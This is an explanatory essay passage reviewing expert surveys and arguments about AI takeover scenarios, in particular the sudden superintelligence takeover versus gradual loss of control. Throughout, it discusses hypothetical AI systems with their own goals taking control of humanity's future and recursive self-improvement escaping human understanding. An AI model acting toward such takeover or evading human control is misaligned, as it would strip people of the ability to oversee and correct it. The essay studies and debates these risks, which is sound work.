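The respondents disagreed widely. The middle half gave the superintelligence scenario between 5% and 20%, and at least one person gave it 70% or more. Their median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die). About 69% said they had lowered their estimate for this scenario since their first year in the field. Some of them may have come to doubt a fast takeoff. Others may have learned of more ways for things to go wrong, which would lower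 this scenario's share because the shares have to add up to 100%.

These results are now dated. In August 2020, ChatGPT was more than two years away, and AI did hardly any of the work of improving AI. The sample was also unusual, because the respondents had chosen to work on the dangers of AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, a survey from 2012–2014 found that people in the more speculative fields put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at around 20%, while ordinary technical researchers put it at around 7%.

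### What researchers have said since

No later survey seems to have repeated the 2020 question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes a lack of data on which scenarios experts find most plausible. In its survey, the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least worried about a catastrophe. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because worried people are more likely to read them.

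AI Impacts asked a much larger group a broader question. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian business article published by Portfolio, AI Impacts emailed nearly 20,000 people who had published in leading AI venues and analysed 1,580 of the replies it received in December 2024. The median respondent gave a 10% chance, up from 5% a year earlier, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was 18.3%. Someone who fears Yudkowsky's nanotechnology and someone who fears Critch's automated companies could both have answered 10%, so the result is not an estimate of how likely either scenario is.

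Wording can also shift the answers to such surveys by decades. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2098.

The October 2023 survey in the same series, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, covered 2,778 researchers. Some of them assessed an argument for explosive progress: once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast in less than five years. Slightly more than half of this group thought the argument had at least an even chance of being broadly correct. But the argument allows several years to reach that pace, so it doesn't describe a takeoff within weeks.

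Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked about takeoff more directly in the early 2010s, in the survey behind *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass people within two years of reaching human level, and a 75% chance that they would within thirty years. A takeoff within weeks would have to be less likely than one within two years.

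The most detailed recent evidence comes from interviews that Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) conducted in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They spoke to 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Sixteen expressed doubts about explosive growth because of technical limits, such as too few chips or too little data, so at least eleven did both.

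The most common worry, raised in 18 interviews, was that automated research would make every other AI risk worse. Another, raised in 17, was that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Both could happen over several years, with many competing AIs. One scientist at a leading AI company objected to the "all or nothing view" in which somebody one day gets self-improvement working, and expected progress to be much more gradual. Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

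Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. A PhD student said that raising the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". This divide doesn't show which side is right. People at the companies see new systems first, but those who already expect automated research may be more likely to take jobs there, and the companies have investors to impress. The sample also wasn't random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and some of the 25 who took part came through recommendations or contacts from an AI safety training programme. Their definition of an intelligence explosion also gave no timescale.

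Other recent surveys are even further from the 2020 question:

- *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if developers carried on as usual. But a million deaths or $100 billion in losses could count as catastrophic, and categories such as "competitive dynamics" don't correspond to takeover scenarios.
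- Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a set of questions meant to test whether AI-driven research would cause an explosion of capabilities. According to Portfolio, the panel's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.
- In *Introducing LEAP*, the average member of the same panel expected 23% of the members to say that AI in 2030 most resembled a "rapid" progress scenario. The institute at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and corrected it after readers objected.

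Some people inside the industry give much higher numbers. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) also quotes Christiano's September warning. People who speak out are not a representative sample, and none of these figures is tied to a particular way the catastrophe would happen.

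Researchers' opinions about the pace of AI may also have shifted. In AI Impacts' survey, 34% of researchers preferred a slower pace over the next five years, and another 34% preferred a faster one. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys may differ too much to compare directly.

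### How arguments moved away from a sudden jump, and partly back

When Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a sharp jump in capability was central to the usual argument for AI risk. Tom Adamczewski's essay "A Shift in Arguments for AI Risk" (2019) describes how the arguments changed after that. Christiano and Grace no longer relied on such a jump, but still thought that misaligned AI could gradually take control of the future. Others worried about dangers that didn't involve misalignment, such as war and misuse. Adamczewski found the newer arguments promising, but most were still sketches, far less detailed than Bostrom's book.

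Ben Garfinkel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, criticised the older arguments in talks and interviews between 2018 and 2020. In those arguments, a very advanced system appears in a world otherwise much like today's. Garfinkel thought it more likely that many less capable systems would come first, so people would encounter the problems earlier and have a chance to fix them. He still wanted people to work on AI risk, but thought the older arguments had received too little scrutiny given their influence.

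Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, rebuilt the case that AI could take over in "AGI Safety from First Principles" (2020), using an argument that doesn't depend on how fast AIs become more intelligent. He argued that people control the future of gorillas because people are more intelligent, and that AIs with their own goals could come to control our future in the same way.

The shift is well documented because these people explained their reasons at the time. It is less clear why so many others came to agree. Language models and other systems were improving fairly steadily as companies gave them more computing power, which made a sudden jump in ability look less likely. Newcomers from policy and mainstream machine learning may also have brought different worries.

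*AI 2027*, published in 2025, brought speed back into the debate. By then leading companies were openly planning to automate AI research. Field and colleagues cite OpenAI's plans to build automated researchers, and a workshop on recursive self-improvement at ICML 2026, one of the largest machine learning conferences. In September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) took up Good's idea. Chan and Winter's co-authors included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark.

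Forecasters also became bolder. A November update from the AI Futures Project, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In late 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself, according to Common Dreams.

Newer accounts bring back the feedback loop but leave out most of the rest of the sudden-takeover story. In them, thousands of AI copies do research at a large company for months, with competitors close behind, and the public already knows that AI can be dangerous. Some of the people who had dropped the idea of a sudden jump, including Christiano, now worry about speed again, but they haven't adopted Yudkowsky's timescale of a week.

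### Why the story became so well known

The best-documented explanation for this scenario's prominence is that it came before the others. Astral Codex Ten calls it the "classic" scenario that started the field. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett wrote in 2021 that it had received far more scrutiny than the others, almost all of which had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. They named it after Bostrom's book because it was the scenario most people remembered from the book, though the book describes many others. They later thought the name was probably a mistake.

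Because this scenario came first, it also affected how people define the subject. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes Ord, who defines a catastrophe as "a single decisive event", not a set of events whose combined effect is bad. Under that definition, a decline with no decisive moment is not an existential catastrophe, however badly it ends. Ord was writing about existential risks in general, so he may not have had the takeover scenario in mind, but someone who starts from his definition will tend to look for sudden disasters.

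A second explanation is that the scenario needs few assumptions about society, because the AI takes over before people can respond. This might have appealed to the programmers and philosophers who founded the field, since they could analyse the problem without knowing much about institutions. The 2020 survey slightly supports this explanation, since people in technical jobs worried somewhat more about technical failures and people in policy worried somewhat more about war and misuse, with differences of roughly 10% against 15%. But nobody has shown that this is why the scenario became prominent.

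Some people focus on this scenario because it is a worst case, in which the AI gives no warning, people get one attempt, and no other AI can help them. They argue that a safety plan that works under those conditions should also work when there is more time. Engineers often reason this way. People who focus on the scenario openly give this reason, so it explains at least some of the attention.

The argument is only partly right. A method that reliably gives an AI good goals would help in nearly every scenario, but it wouldn't stop competition from pushing people out of the economy, as in Critch's Production Web. Preparing for the worst case can also mean giving up plans that work well in milder ones, such as learning from early accidents. Suppose plan A has a 30% chance of preventing a sudden takeover and a 50% chance of preventing a gradual one, while plan B has chances of 5% and 80%. Plan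 A is better only if more than about 55% of the danger comes from sudden takeovers. In the 2020 survey, respondents gave the sudden scenario about a third of the total probability they assigned to AI takeover. With that share, plan B would prevent a takeover 56% of the time and plan A 44%.

The story is also easy to retell, because a plot with one villain and a definite ending suits a film or a short article better than a slow loss of influence does. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours made a video version of the Sable story. *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* accompanies the video and lists its sources along with criticisms of the book. News outlets have also covered the theme. In September 2026, Scripps News ran the headline *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*.

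The scenario's detail may also help explain why it is so well known. Psychologists have shown in experiments that added details make a story more convincing, as Yudkowsky warned in 2008, but no study seems to have measured how much this contributed to the scenario's fame. *AI 2027* also found a large audience with a slower plot involving several AIs, so a detailed story may spread well whether or not the takeover is sudden.

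The scenario may also get attention because a minority believe in it strongly. One writer included a story in which everyone suddenly dies in a widely read introduction to AI risk, despite considering slower takeovers far more likely, explaining that a significant fraction of people working on the problem thought it was the most likely way for the catastrophe to happen. A scenario that a few people consider 70% likely will appear in more books and talks than one that everybody considers 15% likely, even if the average estimates are the same.

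### Does it get too much attention?

Kasirzadeh argues that discussions of existential risk often neglect catastrophes that build up gradually from smaller harms. Critics outside the field object to talk of extinction in general. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher, took part in one of AI Impacts' surveys and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he calls the extinction question "baseless speculation" because it doesn't specify how extinction would happen. He also thinks such ideas obscure more urgent problems. Common Dreams quotes the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who thinks that superintelligence isn't coming and that the danger comes from the people who control AI.

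Van Erven is right that the question leaves out the mechanism. That is a good reason not to cite AI Impacts' 10% in support of the sudden-takeover story, but not a reason to avoid asking the question. Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them, though not to the exclusion of everything else. The answers suggest that researchers are also concerned about more ordinary harms. In the December 2024 survey, 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with the wrong goals.

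In survey experiments published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophes without making them less worried about immediate harms. This is some direct evidence that such reading doesn't distract the public, which answers part of the objection. But the experiments didn't measure how researchers spend their time or how funders spend their money, and that is where gradual scenarios are most likely to be neglected.

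The usual defence of studying the scenario is that even a small chance of extinction matters. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million deaths on average. This is a good reason to take AI extinction seriously, but it applies equally to every other route to extinction. If a gradual takeover is twice as likely and would also kill everyone, the same calculation gives it twice the weight. Defenders need another reason to give the sudden version extra attention. One is that a sudden takeover would leave no time to prepare later, which is a reasonable argument for doing some of the work early.

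The scenario's fame can also make people too relaxed about other ways AI could take over. Carlsmith has said he wrote parts of his 2021 report to answer the idea that we are fine without something like the brain-in-a-box scenario. Someone who has heard only that version might find its nanotechnology implausible and conclude that AI takeover is impossible. In Koçak and colleagues' analysis of podcast arguments, the optimists' most common reason for rejecting existential risk was that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. That objection applies to sudden takeover but much less to the gradual scenarios, several of which don't require superintelligence.
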